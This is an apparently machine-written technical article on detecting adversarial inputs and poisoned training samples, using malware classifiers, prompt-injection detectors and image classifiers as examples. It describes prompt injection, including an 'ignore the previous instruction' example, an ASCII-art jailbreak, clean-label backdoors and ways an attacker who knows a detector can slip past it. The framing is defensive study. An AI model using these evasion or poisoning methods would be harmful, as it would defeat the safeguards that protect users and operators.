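# Detecting attack inputs and injected training samples: statistical filters, trained detectors and human analysts

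## What has to be detected and how a detector is scored

A machine-learning system derives a rule from examples and applies it to new inputs. An attacker can craft an input that the rule gets wrong, which security researchers call evasion, or plant examples in the training data so that the system learns a wrong rule, which they call poisoning. Both are older than the current generation of AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), cites 2004 work on evading spam filters and dates the first known poisoning attack, on software that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006. Detection is the attempt to catch the crafted inputs and planted examples before they do harm.

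### Two ways into one system

Suppose a company runs a malware classifier, a program that reads a file and decides whether to block it, and retrains the classifier every week on newly collected files. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected files of this kind for *EMBER2024*, a public dataset for testing such classifiers. They took 50,500 files for each of 64 weeks, half of them malicious, from VirusTotal, which runs every submitted file through about 70 antivirus products. They labeled each file using a rescan at least 30 days after it first appeared. A file counted as benign if no product flagged it and as malicious if at least five unrelated products did, and they discarded the rest.

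An attacker can alter the files that a classifier judges. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often slightly, so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. For example, a malware author can pad a working malicious program with text copied from office software until the classifier accepts it as harmless. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, describe spammers doing much the same with "good words" from legitimate mail. Unlike someone altering a photograph, the malware author must make sure the program still runs.

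Language models add two more kinds of attack input, prompt injections and jailbreaks. Suppose the company uses a model to write short summaries of suspicious files for its analysts. The model receives the company's instructions and the file's text as one string, so it can treat a sentence in the file as an instruction. A prompt injection exploits this. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an application asks a model to summarise the Declaration of Independence, but an attacker has added a line telling the model to ignore the previous instruction and output "Injected.", and the model does so. A jailbreak targets the refusals that developers have trained into a model. Vassilev and colleagues describe one in which the user draws a forbidden word in ASCII art and gets help that the chatbot would refuse if the word were typed normally. An injected instruction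 may ask for something harmless, so a filter for harmful requests cannot replace an injection detector.

Attackers can also tamper with the data from which the classifier learns. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, point out that defenders often gather malware for training from public repositories and from honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attacks, and that attackers can add samples to both. A training example planted by an attacker is called an injected or poisoned sample. Miller and colleagues give an example from spam filtering, in which the attacker sends messages full of ordinary wording from a blacklisted address. The operator's system labels them as spam, and the filter learns to treat ordinary wording as a sign of spam.

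A backdoor is a learned fault that shows only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. In the best-known early demonstration, from 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. The resulting classifier assigned any image with the patch to the attacker's class and otherwise behaved normally. An attacker could target the malware company by adding an odd but harmless sequence of bytes to benign programs and submitting them to a threat feed. The antivirus products would correctly find the files harmless, and the files would enter the training set labeled as benign. The retrained classifier would then treat the sequence as a sign of harmless software, and the attacker could add it to malware. Researchers call such attacks "clean-label" because nobody falsifies a label.

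The company can place checks along this path. A detector next to the classifier scores each file as it arrives. Before the weekly retraining, statistical tests compare the new batch with a clean reference set of files that the company has reason to trust. Other tests search the labelled training set for examples that look planted. Analysts then examine what these checks flag, and their answers become labels for the next round. Each check partly makes up for the limits of the others. A thousand planted files may each look unremarkable but together shift the batch. A test on the batch does not by itself identify the files responsible, and an analyst who could settle any one case has time for only a few. The delay before labelling helps the defender, because a planted file that waits a month for its label can go through many tests before any model learns from it.

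### Scores, thresholds and counts

A detector gives each sample $x$ a suspicion score $s(x)$ and flags the sample if the score exceeds a threshold $t$. Some detectors flag low scores instead. In the experiments in *PIShield* (2025), which introduced a detector for prompt injection, PIShield flags samples that score above the threshold, while two rival detectors flag samples that score below it. What follows applies to both conventions, provided it is clear which one is in use.

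Suppose that 10,000 files arrive, that 100 of them are attacks, and that the detector scores them as below (the counts are invented).

| Suspicion score | Attack files | Clean files |
|---|---:|---:|
| Above 0.9 | 10 | 99 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 85 | 396 |
| Below 0.5 | 5 | 9,405 |
| All files | 100 | 9,900 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags 95 attacks and 495 clean files. Its detection rate (also called recall or the true positive rate) is the share of attack samples flagged, 95/100 or 95%. Its false positive rate is the share of clean samples flagged, 495/9,900 or 5%. Its precision is the share of flagged samples that are attacks, 95/590 or about 16%, so an analyst checking the alarms would open about five clean files for every attack. Precision depends on both the quality of the detector and how rare attacks are.

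If the company finds 495 false alarms too many, it can raise the threshold to 0.9. The false positive rate then falls to 1%, but the detection rate falls to 10% and precision to about 9%. In this example the files with the highest scores are mostly clean, so the stricter threshold still flags clean files but misses most of the attacks.

AUROC summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack sample scores higher than a random clean one. The 100 attack files and 9,900 clean files in the table form 990,000 pairs. If we count each pair in the same score band as half a pair, the attack file scores higher in about 938,000 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. Despite this high AUROC, the detector misses 90% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

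The reason lies in what the number averages. Plot the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the result is the ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic); AUROC is the area under it:

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \text{TPR}(f)\,df$$

where $\text{TPR}(f)$ is the detection rate at false positive rate $f$. The stretch from $f = 0$ to $f = 0.01$ is one hundredth of the width of the plot and can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A detector that catches nothing at all below a 1% false positive rate and everything above it would score 0.99. If the company can only operate inside that first hundredth, nearly all of the AUROC describes thresholds that it will never use.

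Security applications tend to operate at low false positive rates. Joyce and colleagues write that many malware detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%, and Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, set the requirement at 0.01% or lower. EMBER2024 contains 25,250 benign files for a single week. A 1% false positive rate on those files would produce about 250 false alarms, and a 0.01% rate would produce two or three.

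Jacob and colleagues measured how much this matters for detectors of prompt injection. They used about 24,000 samples to test existing detectors and several language models they had trained for the task, setting each threshold to reach a chosen false positive rate. PromptGuard, from Meta, and InjecGuard are existing detectors; the last four rows are models that the researchers trained.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 0.1% false positives |
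|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| FLAN-T5-small | 0.942 | 7.6% | 3.1% |
| FLAN-T5-base | 0.971 | 70.7% | 34.7% |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.985 | 55.6% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |

FLAN-T5-small has a higher AUROC than either of the existing detectors but catches fewer attacks than both. Rankings can also change between two low false positive rates. InjecGuard catches more attacks than PromptGuard at 1% but fewer at 0.1%. The researchers trained their own models on data from the same benchmark, though from different source datasets, so a neutral test would probably show a smaller gap between those models and the older detectors. But AUROC and detection rate also disagree among the four models they trained on the same data. FLAN-T5-large has a higher AUROC than FLAN-T5-base but catches fewer attacks at a 1% false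 positive rate. A useful report therefore gives the detection rate at a stated false positive rate that the operator could tolerate.

These problems are already known in the field. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) listed inappropriate performance measures among its common pitfalls, and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still refers researchers to that list before they design an experiment.

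### What the attacker knows about the detector

A detection rate also depends on what the attacker knows. Researchers usually describe the attacker's knowledge of the target model as white-box (everything), black-box (little or nothing beyond the ability to submit inputs) or grey-box (something in between). *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) separately distinguishes three levels of knowledge of the detector.

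An attacker with zero knowledge does not know that a detector exists. In the malware example, he alters his file until it passes the classifier and ignores how odd the file has become. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the detector's design but not its trained parameters. He can build an imitation from similar data, adjust the file until it passes both the classifier and the imitation, and hope that it also passes the real detector. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the parameters too, so he can compute the suspicion score of every candidate file and edit until one passes the classifier and stays below the detector's threshold.

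Researchers disagree about how much knowledge of a defence they should assume an attacker has. Miller and colleagues accept that an attacker may know the classifier completely, but find it less plausible that the attacker also fully knows a detector deployed with it. Vassilev and colleagues want new defences tested against strong adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, because more powerful attacks have repeatedly broken published defences soon after they appeared. Assuming that the attacker knows the detector seems safer for the malware company. Anyone who can submit files and see which ones get through learns something about the classifier and detector together. Publishing a detector can reveal even more. Jacob and colleagues released both their benchmark and their source code, from which an attacker could train a close copy. Researchers who measure a detection rate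 against attackers unaware of the detector should at least report that they did so.

### Unusual is not the same as malicious

A detector that compares samples with clean data measures how unusual a sample is. The company using it wants to know whether somebody made the sample to do harm, which cannot be calculated from how unusual the sample is.

Many clean samples are unusual. Malware authors often compress or "pack" their programs, which leaves files that do not parse properly, but a legitimate publisher may also pack an installer, and a detector that relies on parsing errors will score it high. What counts as unusual also depends on the detector's training data. When Jacob and colleagues left chatbot conversations out of that data, their detector raised more false alarms on harmless chat. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that passed inputs it could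 not classify confidently to security analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such inputs. Some of the rest may have been ordinary phishing rather than false alarms, but being hard to classify was weak evidence of tampering. The tampering was crude, mostly cropping, masking or blurring of images.

Attacks can also look ordinary. EMBER2024 includes a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged at first but enough products flagged later. Here the classifier is the detector and malware is the attack. On the regular test files, the classifier detected 94.48% of the malware at a 1% false positive rate. When Joyce and colleagues mixed the challenge files with the benign test files, the AUROC was 0.954, but the area under the precision versus detection rate curve was only 0.572, where 1 would be perfect.

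That figure is low partly because only about 2% of the files in the mixture were malicious, and precision falls when attacks are rare. But rarity doesn't fully explain it. In another of the researchers' tests, malware from 75 families absent from the training data made up under 1% of the mixture, yet the same measure was 0.899. The challenge files are therefore harder to tell from benign software than malware from new families is.

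Training data has the same problem. Miller and colleagues separate poisoned samples that are untypical of their domain, such as a photograph of a bird in a collection of vehicles, from typical samples that carry a wrong label. A search for outliers may find the bird, but it is unlikely to flag a normal picture of a truck labelled as a car unless it also checks the label against the content. That check does not detect a clean-label backdoor, because the label matches the content.

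Benchmarks can understate the gap. Joyce and colleagues discarded files on which too few antivirus products agreed, and these are likely to include many of the files where it is hardest to tell an unusual program from a malicious one. The malware company cannot discard such files, because it has to block or pass every file on the day it arrives.

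## Building a clean reference and setting the alarm threshold

A detector that scores how unusual a file is needs two separate sets of clean files. It compares each new file with the first set, the reference, and its operator uses the second to decide how high a score must be to raise an alarm. The malware-detection company has to collect both sets while attackers are also submitting files.

### Where clean samples come from

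The training set is too large for the company to check by hand, but a reference set can be much smaller. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, assumed that the operator of a spam filter had only 200 trusted emails. They scored each new training email by its distance to the fifth-nearest trusted email with the same label, and discarded those that scored too high. Poison amounting to 20% of the training set raised the filter's error rate from 11.2% to 19.5% without this screening, but only to 11.4% with it. The poison was fairly easy to catch because the attack maximised damage and put no limit on how unusual an email could look. Emails with flipped labels did less damage to an unscreened filter but were much harder to detect.

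Hand-checking works only if the checkers can see the tampering. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested this with 48 people from three data-labelling companies. Each of 16 sets held 1,000 small photographs, 100 of them poisoned by a different attack for each set. Three people checked each set, seeing every image with its label. They missed about 11% of the poisoned images when the attack changed both image and label, and over 86% when it changed only the image. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images. At those rates, checking would cut the poisoned share from 10% to about 1.3% for attacks that change both image and label, but only to about 9.5% for attacks that change the image alone. The study covered a single image dataset, and an analyst who takes a program apart may do better than someone looking briefly at a small photograph.

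Another source is data from before the attack began. This assumes that the company knows when that was, and that the old files still resemble the new ones. In *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks*, Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2020) explicitly assume both that a safe subset exists when training starts and that it comes from the same distribution as the data the model will later receive. These assumptions conflict, since older files are more likely to predate the attack but less likely to resemble current ones. Age does help with labels, as it did for the "challenge" files in EMBER2024, but it doesn't help against a clean-label backdoor.

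If no source is trustworthy, the company can try to pick out a clean subset automatically. The method that Zeng and colleagues propose, Meta-Sift, rests on the idea that a model trained only on clean samples will predict planted ones badly. It therefore looks for the way of splitting the data $D$ that makes this failure as large as possible:

$$B^* = \arg\max_{B} \sum_{z \in D \setminus B} L(\theta^*(B), z), \qquad \theta^*(B) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{z \in B} L(\theta, z)$$

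Here $B$ is the part used for training, $\theta^*(B)$ is the model trained on it, and $L$ is the loss, which measures the model's error on a sample $z$. $B$ must contain at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the data, where $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the poisoned fraction. Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts them by gradient methods. It repeats this from several random starts, combines the weights, and keeps the samples with the highest weights in each class.

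The method can discard most of the clean data, because a reference of under 1% of the dataset is often enough, but it must keep out every planted sample. Ordinary outlier detectors do this badly. Zeng and colleagues tried one that uses a model trained on the poisoned data to reconstruct a typical image of each class, then selects the images closest to it. Against one clean-label backdoor, none of the images it selected from the attacked class were clean, while a random selection would have been 90% clean. Meta-Sift selected only clean images under a wide range of attacks.

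That result depends on most samples being clean and on planted samples being hard to predict from the clean ones. The planted samples in the 2022 tests were hard to predict, but an attacker who knows the method has a reason to look for poison that is easier to predict.

### What a few planted samples do to a reference

Zeng and colleagues also added planted samples to the clean reference that each of five defences needs. The defences do different jobs, so each has its own measure.

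| Defence and its job | Planted samples in the reference | Measure | Clean reference | Contaminated reference |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Frequency Detector: finds poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Poison caught (higher is better) | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD: finds backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | AUROC (higher is better) | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| I-BAU: removes backdoors | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success (lower is better) | 12.6% | 81.8% |
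| Neural Cleanse: removes backdoors | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success (lower is better) | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| MW-Net: trains despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Model accuracy (higher is better) | 91.2% | 81.8% |

The damage from a contaminated reference varies widely between defences. A single planted image ruined the Frequency Detector, while MW-Net lost about nine points of accuracy with a fifth of its reference mislabelled. Hand-checking is not good enough for the most sensitive defences, even where people are good at it. If 1.3% of the images that pass inspection are poisoned, a reference of 100 such images has roughly a 73% chance of containing at least one.

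A detector that keeps relearning what is normal gives an attacker repeated chances to contaminate its reference. A classic example is a detector of traffic floods on Abilene, a backbone network that linked 12 sites in the United States. It used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which traffic varied most, treated variation along them as normal, and scored each five-minute measurement by how much of it lay outside them. An attacker could therefore make traffic on one route more variable during the training week, and the detector would learn to treat that variation as normal. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) raised the share of missed floods from 4% to 24% by adding an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links. When they increased the extra traffic gradually over three weeks,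 with the detector retrained on each week's traffic, a flood had a 50% chance of going undetected.

The same group published a replacement detector in *Antidote* (2009), and Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, explains how it works. PCA measures spread by the standard deviation, which a few extreme values can inflate. Antidote uses the median absolute deviation:

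$$\text{MAD} = \text{median}_i\,\bigl|\,r_i - \text{median}(r_1,\dots,r_T)\,\bigr|$$

The readings 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a standard deviation of about 1.6 and a median absolute deviation (MAD) of 1. If an attacker changes the 14 to 1,000, the standard deviation rises to about 442 but the MAD is still 1. An attacker has to control half the data to push the MAD arbitrarily far, though a smaller share can still move it somewhat.

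The alarm threshold needs the same protection, because the operator also estimates it from data that the attacker may have tampered with. The original threshold was calculated as if the scores followed a normal distribution, which they didn't. Nelson fitted a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values, and estimated its centre and width with the median and the MAD.

On clean traffic the two detectors performed about equally well. With 10% extra traffic, the original became much worse and Antidote only slightly worse. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Integrity Attack Case Study*, report that Antidote also raises fewer false alarms when poisoned. The measured false positive rates may be too low, however, because Nelson had no certified clean traffic. He counted a measurement as benign only if it lay close to a smoothed trend, which excluded the unusual but innocent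 traffic most likely to cause false alarms. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, had already found that the original detector was difficult to tune on two real networks, even with no attacker involved.

### When the clean data changes

Clean data can change for ordinary reasons, and researchers call this change drift. For example, when a popular compiler gets a new version, every program built with it looks slightly different from the files in the reference. Even a small change matters at low false positive rates. Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution and drift raises all of them by half a standard deviation. A threshold set for 1% false positives now gives about 3.4%, and one set for 0.01% gives about 0.064%, which is more than six times as many false alarms as planned.

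A frozen reference produces more false alarms every month. Refreshing it with recent files lowers the false-alarm rate again but lets an attacker contribute to the reference, which freezing prevents. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, mathematically analyzed a detector that scores inputs by their distance from a continually updated average. They found that an unconstrained attacker can poison it effectively, but that the attack can become arbitrarily difficult if he controls only part of the traffic or if the operator steps in when false positives exceed a limit.

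Whether to freeze or refresh the reference depends on who can write to its source. A company that collects files from a public feed should freeze its reference for as long as it can tolerate the false alarms, and refresh it only with files that have passed a check the attacker doesn't control. If the files come from its own build servers, it can refresh much more freely. The company should also preferably hide the effect of each update from outsiders, because Cheng and colleagues warn that an attacker who can alternate between feeding the learner and testing it may find out whether his samples got in.

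Refreshing the reference can go wrong in two ways. First, if the company compares each new reference only with the last one, it can miss slow drift. A quantity that grows by 5% a week looks harmless at each step but is over 12 times its starting value after a year, so the company should keep its oldest trusted reference and compare new ones with that as well. Second, if the company refreshes with only the files that the detector passed, the detector flags more clean files after each refresh. Suppose the threshold flags 1% of clean files. The files that pass lack the highest-scoring 1%, so a new threshold that flags 1% of them flags about 2% of all clean files. After ten such refreshes it flags about 10%, even if the incoming files have not changed. To prevent this, analysts can check a random sample of the flagged files and put the clean ones back, weighted to also represent the clean flagged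 files that nobody checked.

### From a score to a p-value

A raw suspicion score has no natural scale. To give it one, the company scores $n$ clean files that it did not use to build the detector. For a new file with score $s$, it then computes

$$p(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

where $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the scores of the held-out clean files. If there are 999 of them and five score at least as high as the new file, the p-value is 6/1,000, or 0.6%. The company flags the file if the p-value is no greater than the false positive rate that it has chosen.

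The rule works because a new clean file is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ clean files. Its chance of landing in the top 1% is therefore at most 1%, whatever the detector or the distribution of scores. The held-out files must not also be in the reference. A file in the reference is its own nearest neighbour, so it would score too low and lower the threshold.

With $n$ clean samples, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a false positive rate of 0.01% needs at least 9,999 samples. 200 trusted emails could not support a rate below about 0.5%. With exactly 9,999 samples, the company flags a file only if it scores above every clean one, so a single file sets the threshold. About one time in 20, the true false positive rate will be more than three times the intended one. A single planted file with a very high score would also stop the company from flagging anything that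 scores lower. With 99,999 clean files, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, and the true rate is typically within about a third of the target.

Treating every rank as equally likely assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the new clean file in with the held-out ones would make no statistical difference. This holds if all the files are independent draws from one unchanging source. Drift breaks the assumption, and so does selective collection, such as when a company calibrates on files that every antivirus product labeled harmless but must also judge disputed ones. A subset chosen by Meta-Sift has the same weakness. It may contain no poison and serve well as a reference, but Meta-Sift tends to select samples that are easy to predict, so a threshold set on them will probably be too low for ordinary clean data. Near-duplicates are a subtler problem, because 10,000 files that include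 3,000 builds of one installer carry much less information than 10,000 independent files.

Even where the assumption holds, the threshold limits only the average false positive rate. An overall rate of 0.1% could mean 5% on the 2% of files that come from small publishers and zero on the rest. If that matters, the company can calibrate each group separately, but it then needs thousands of clean files for each one. The p-value also does not measure how many attacks the detector will catch.

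### Why rare attacks need a very low false positive rate

Suppose that a service receives 1,000,000 inputs a day, that 100 of them are attacks, and that its detector catches 95. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Attacks caught | Precision |
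|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 95 | 16% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 95 | 90% |

Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because even a detector that caught all 100 attacks would have a precision of only 1% at a 1% false positive rate. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate must fall to about $\pi d$, which here is just under one in 10,000.

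Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to computer security. He imagined a small installation that logs 1,000,000 audit records a day, with two attempted intrusions that each leave traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusive record would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught a more realistic 70% of those records at the same false positive rate, the share of real alarms would fall to 58%. Axelsson expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to learn to ignore them all, and he doubted that existing methods could reach such a low false positive rate. He acknowledged that he had guessed the number of intrusions, and most operators today would also have to guess how many attacks they receive. The argument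 still holds if the guess is wrong, as long as attacks are rare.

Sommer and Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why researchers published so many network anomaly detectors while operators used so few. They argued that real traffic varies far more than laboratory data, that errors have worse consequences than in most other uses of machine learning, and that an analyst who learns that something is unusual still has to work out what it means. Stanford lecture slides that cite the paper recommend giving the detector a narrower task, combining measurements over suitable intervals, filtering the alerts afterwards and attaching information that speeds up inspection. Combining measurements helps partly because the detector makes fewer separate decisions. At the same false alarm rate, a detector that judges 10,000 user sessions instead of 1,000,000 single requests raises about a hundredth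 as many false alarms.

### Choosing the threshold from costs

Nothing so far determines which false positive rate is right. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the two easy answers as failures: responding to every alarm is expensive when most are false, and ignoring them makes the detector useless. An operator can do better by putting a price on each outcome. Let $C_m$ be the cost of a missed attack, $C_r$ the cost of refusing or delaying a legitimate user, and $C_a$ the cost of an analyst's time for one alarm. With $N$ inputs a day, the expected daily cost is

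$$N\pi(1-d)\,C_m + N(1-\pi)f\,C_r + N\bigl[\pi d + (1-\pi)f\bigr]C_a$$

This example uses the same 1,000,000 inputs and 100 attacks, but the detection rate now falls as the threshold rises, as it does in practice. We assume that stopping a legitimate user costs \$5 and that an analyst spends ten minutes on each alarm, which costs \$10. The three settings below are invented, and the last three columns give the daily cost for different values of $C_m$.

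| False positive rate | Detection rate | Missed attack costs \$100 | Missed attack costs \$2,000 | Missed attack costs \$20,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 95% | \$151,435 | \$160,935 | \$250,935 |
| 0.05% | 80% | \$10,300 | \$48,300 | \$408,300 |
| 0.01% | 60% | \$6,100 | \$82,100 | \$802,100 |

Each setting is the cheapest for one of the three costs of a missed attack. Most of the work is therefore in estimating that cost to within a factor of about ten, which may matter more than small differences between detectors.

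The same prices give a rule for a single input. Flagging it is worthwhile if the probability that it is an attack, given its score, exceeds

$$\frac{C_a + C_r}{C_m + C_r}$$

With a missed attack at \$2,000, this is 15/2,005, or about 0.75%, so it pays to examine an input even if only one in 134 with that score is an attack. Comparing this figure with the precision of all alarms together is a mistake, because the overall precision includes the better alarms above a stricter threshold. At a 1% false positive rate, the overall precision is 0.94%, which is above 0.75%. But moving from 0.05% to 1% catches 15 more attacks and adds about 9,500 false alarms, so only 0.16% of the added alarms are real, which is well below 0.75%.

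The formula also assumes that the company can buy as much analyst time as it wants. At a 1% false positive rate, it would need about 210 analysts working eight-hour days. If the budget covers only 600 investigations a day, the company has to raise the threshold until it gets no more than 600 alarms a day, or leave some alarms unexamined.

The malware company can tolerate more false alarms on training files than on incoming files, because a false alarm on a training file removes only one example among many, while one on an incoming file blocks a program that a customer wants to run. A filter on incoming mail that discarded 10% of legitimate messages would be unusable. But when Paudice and colleagues set their threshold to discard an expected 10% of the clean training emails, the spam filter's error rate on unpoisoned data rose only from 11.2% to 11.7%.

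## Scoring one input against clean data

Some detectors need only clean samples, so the malware company can build one without collecting attacks or guessing what the next one will look like. Such a detector measures how far an input lies from clean data, how badly a model of clean data reproduces it, or how altering the input changes the classifier's answer. Researchers developed most of these scores between 2017 and 2019, mainly on images. Many of these researchers still used attack examples to set weights or choose between options, so their results partly measure how well a detector handles attacks they already had.

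Most of the tests used images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), SVHN (house numbers) or ImageNet (larger photographs). The attacks mostly follow the classifier's gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step in the direction that increases this error, while the basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) take many small ones. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) search for a very small change that still produces a wrong answer.

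### Distance and density

Two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel, so most detectors compare activations, the numbers that a neural network computes inside itself while processing an input. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used the last hidden layer, where images of one class tend to lie close together. If the classifier assigns an input $x$ to class $t$, their detector estimates how densely clean members of that class surround it:

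$$\hat K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $X_t$ is the set of clean training samples of class $t$, $\phi$ gives the activations, and $\sigma$ is the bandwidth, which determines how quickly a sample's influence fades with distance. A low density is suspicious because if an attacker alters a picture of a dog so that the classifier labels it a truck, the picture's activations should still lie some way from those of real trucks.

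The bandwidth $\sigma$ matters a good deal. A clean sample at distance 2 adds 0.018 to the sum if $\sigma$ is 1, but 0.78 if $\sigma$ is 4. A small bandwidth makes ordinary inputs that fall between the stored samples look strange, and a large one makes nearly everything look normal.

Feinman and colleagues added a second score for attacked inputs that land close to the wrong class. They ran each image through the network 50 times, switching off random units each time, and measured how much the outputs varied. On CIFAR-10, a long run of BIM lowered the density of 98.8% of images but raised this variation for only 4%, because it pushes images so far into the wrong class that the network misclassifies them with high confidence. They therefore combined the two scores with a logistic regression trained on examples of the attacks. The combined detector had an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10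 and 0.902 on SVHN. They did not tabulate detection rates at a fixed false positive rate.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports that density alone caught CW examples on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the altered images had a higher density than the originals. Feinman and colleagues had found that density fell for 92% of images in a CW attack on CIFAR-10, but they used a version that changes a few pixels by a large amount. Density probably works better against large changes than small ones.

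Kernel density treats every direction in the space of activations alike. Clean data usually varies much more in some directions than in others, and the Mahalanobis distance takes account of this. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean activations $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, which records how the activations vary around those means. The suspicion score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

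$$s(x) = \min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose a class has two uncorrelated activations with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean, but the first has a score of $2^2/4 = 1$ and the second $2^2/0.25 = 16$. Clean samples have a standard deviation of 2 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second, so (2, 0) is quite normal at one standard deviation from the mean, while (0, 2) is four standard deviations away.

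This score needs only clean data. The full version that Lee and colleagues recommend first nudges each input slightly in the direction that makes it look more normal, then adds up scores from several layers, with weights that they fitted on attack samples. They tested both versions on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using house numbers as unusual but innocent inputs. At a 5% false positive rate, the plain score from the last layer flagged 54.5% of the house numbers. The full version flagged 96.4% when they tuned it on house numbers, but only 75.8% when they tuned it on FGSM attacks.

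A third measure, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), looks at how the distances to an input's neighbours are spread. Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by four, while doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. In a space with many dimensions, almost all of the volume near a point lies close to the edge of the ball around it, so the nearest neighbours are all about equally far away. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) turns this into a score:

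$$\text{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\bigl(r_k(x)/r_i(x)\bigr)}$$

where $r_i(x)$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest of $k$ clean neighbours. With three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the estimate is about 1.4. With neighbours at 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is about 19. The argument for using it as a detector is that clean images lie near a surface with few dimensions, while an attacker can change every pixel and so moves the image just off that surface, where its neighbours come from several different regions.

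The published detector computes LID at every layer from an input's 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a batch of 100 clean samples. It then gives the LID values to a classifier trained on clean, noisy and attacked images. The researchers also chose the number of neighbours by how well the detector did on attacks. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) reported in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that LID was ineffective against adversarial examples made on a different network, which is how an attacker without access to the target network would often make them.

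Lee and colleagues compared all three approaches on the same CIFAR-10 classifier. They tuned each detector either on the attack it was tested on or on FGSM alone. The table gives AUROC.

| Detector | BIM, tuned on BIM | BIM, tuned on FGSM | DeepFool, tuned on DeepFool | DeepFool, tuned on FGSM | CW, tuned on CW | CW, tuned on FGSM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kernel density with classifier confidence | 0.823 | 0.162 | 0.811 | 0.768 | 0.559 | 0.563 |
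| LID | 0.963 | 0.954 | 0.885 | 0.719 | 0.822 | 0.775 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.916 | 0.781 | 0.958 | 0.939 |

The figure of 0.162 is much worse than guessing. After tuning on FGSM, the density detector ranked BIM images as less suspicious than clean ones in about 84% of pairs. This is probably because a detector that learns to flag low confidence will pass images that BIM has pushed deep into the wrong class, a problem Feinman and colleagues had already run into. Mahalanobis distance held up best, though its score also fell a lot against DeepFool. The paper's introduction presents nearly the same CW figures for LID and Mahalanobis as detection rates at a 5% false positive rate, but the results label them as AUROC, so they should not be compared with the detection rates of other detectors.

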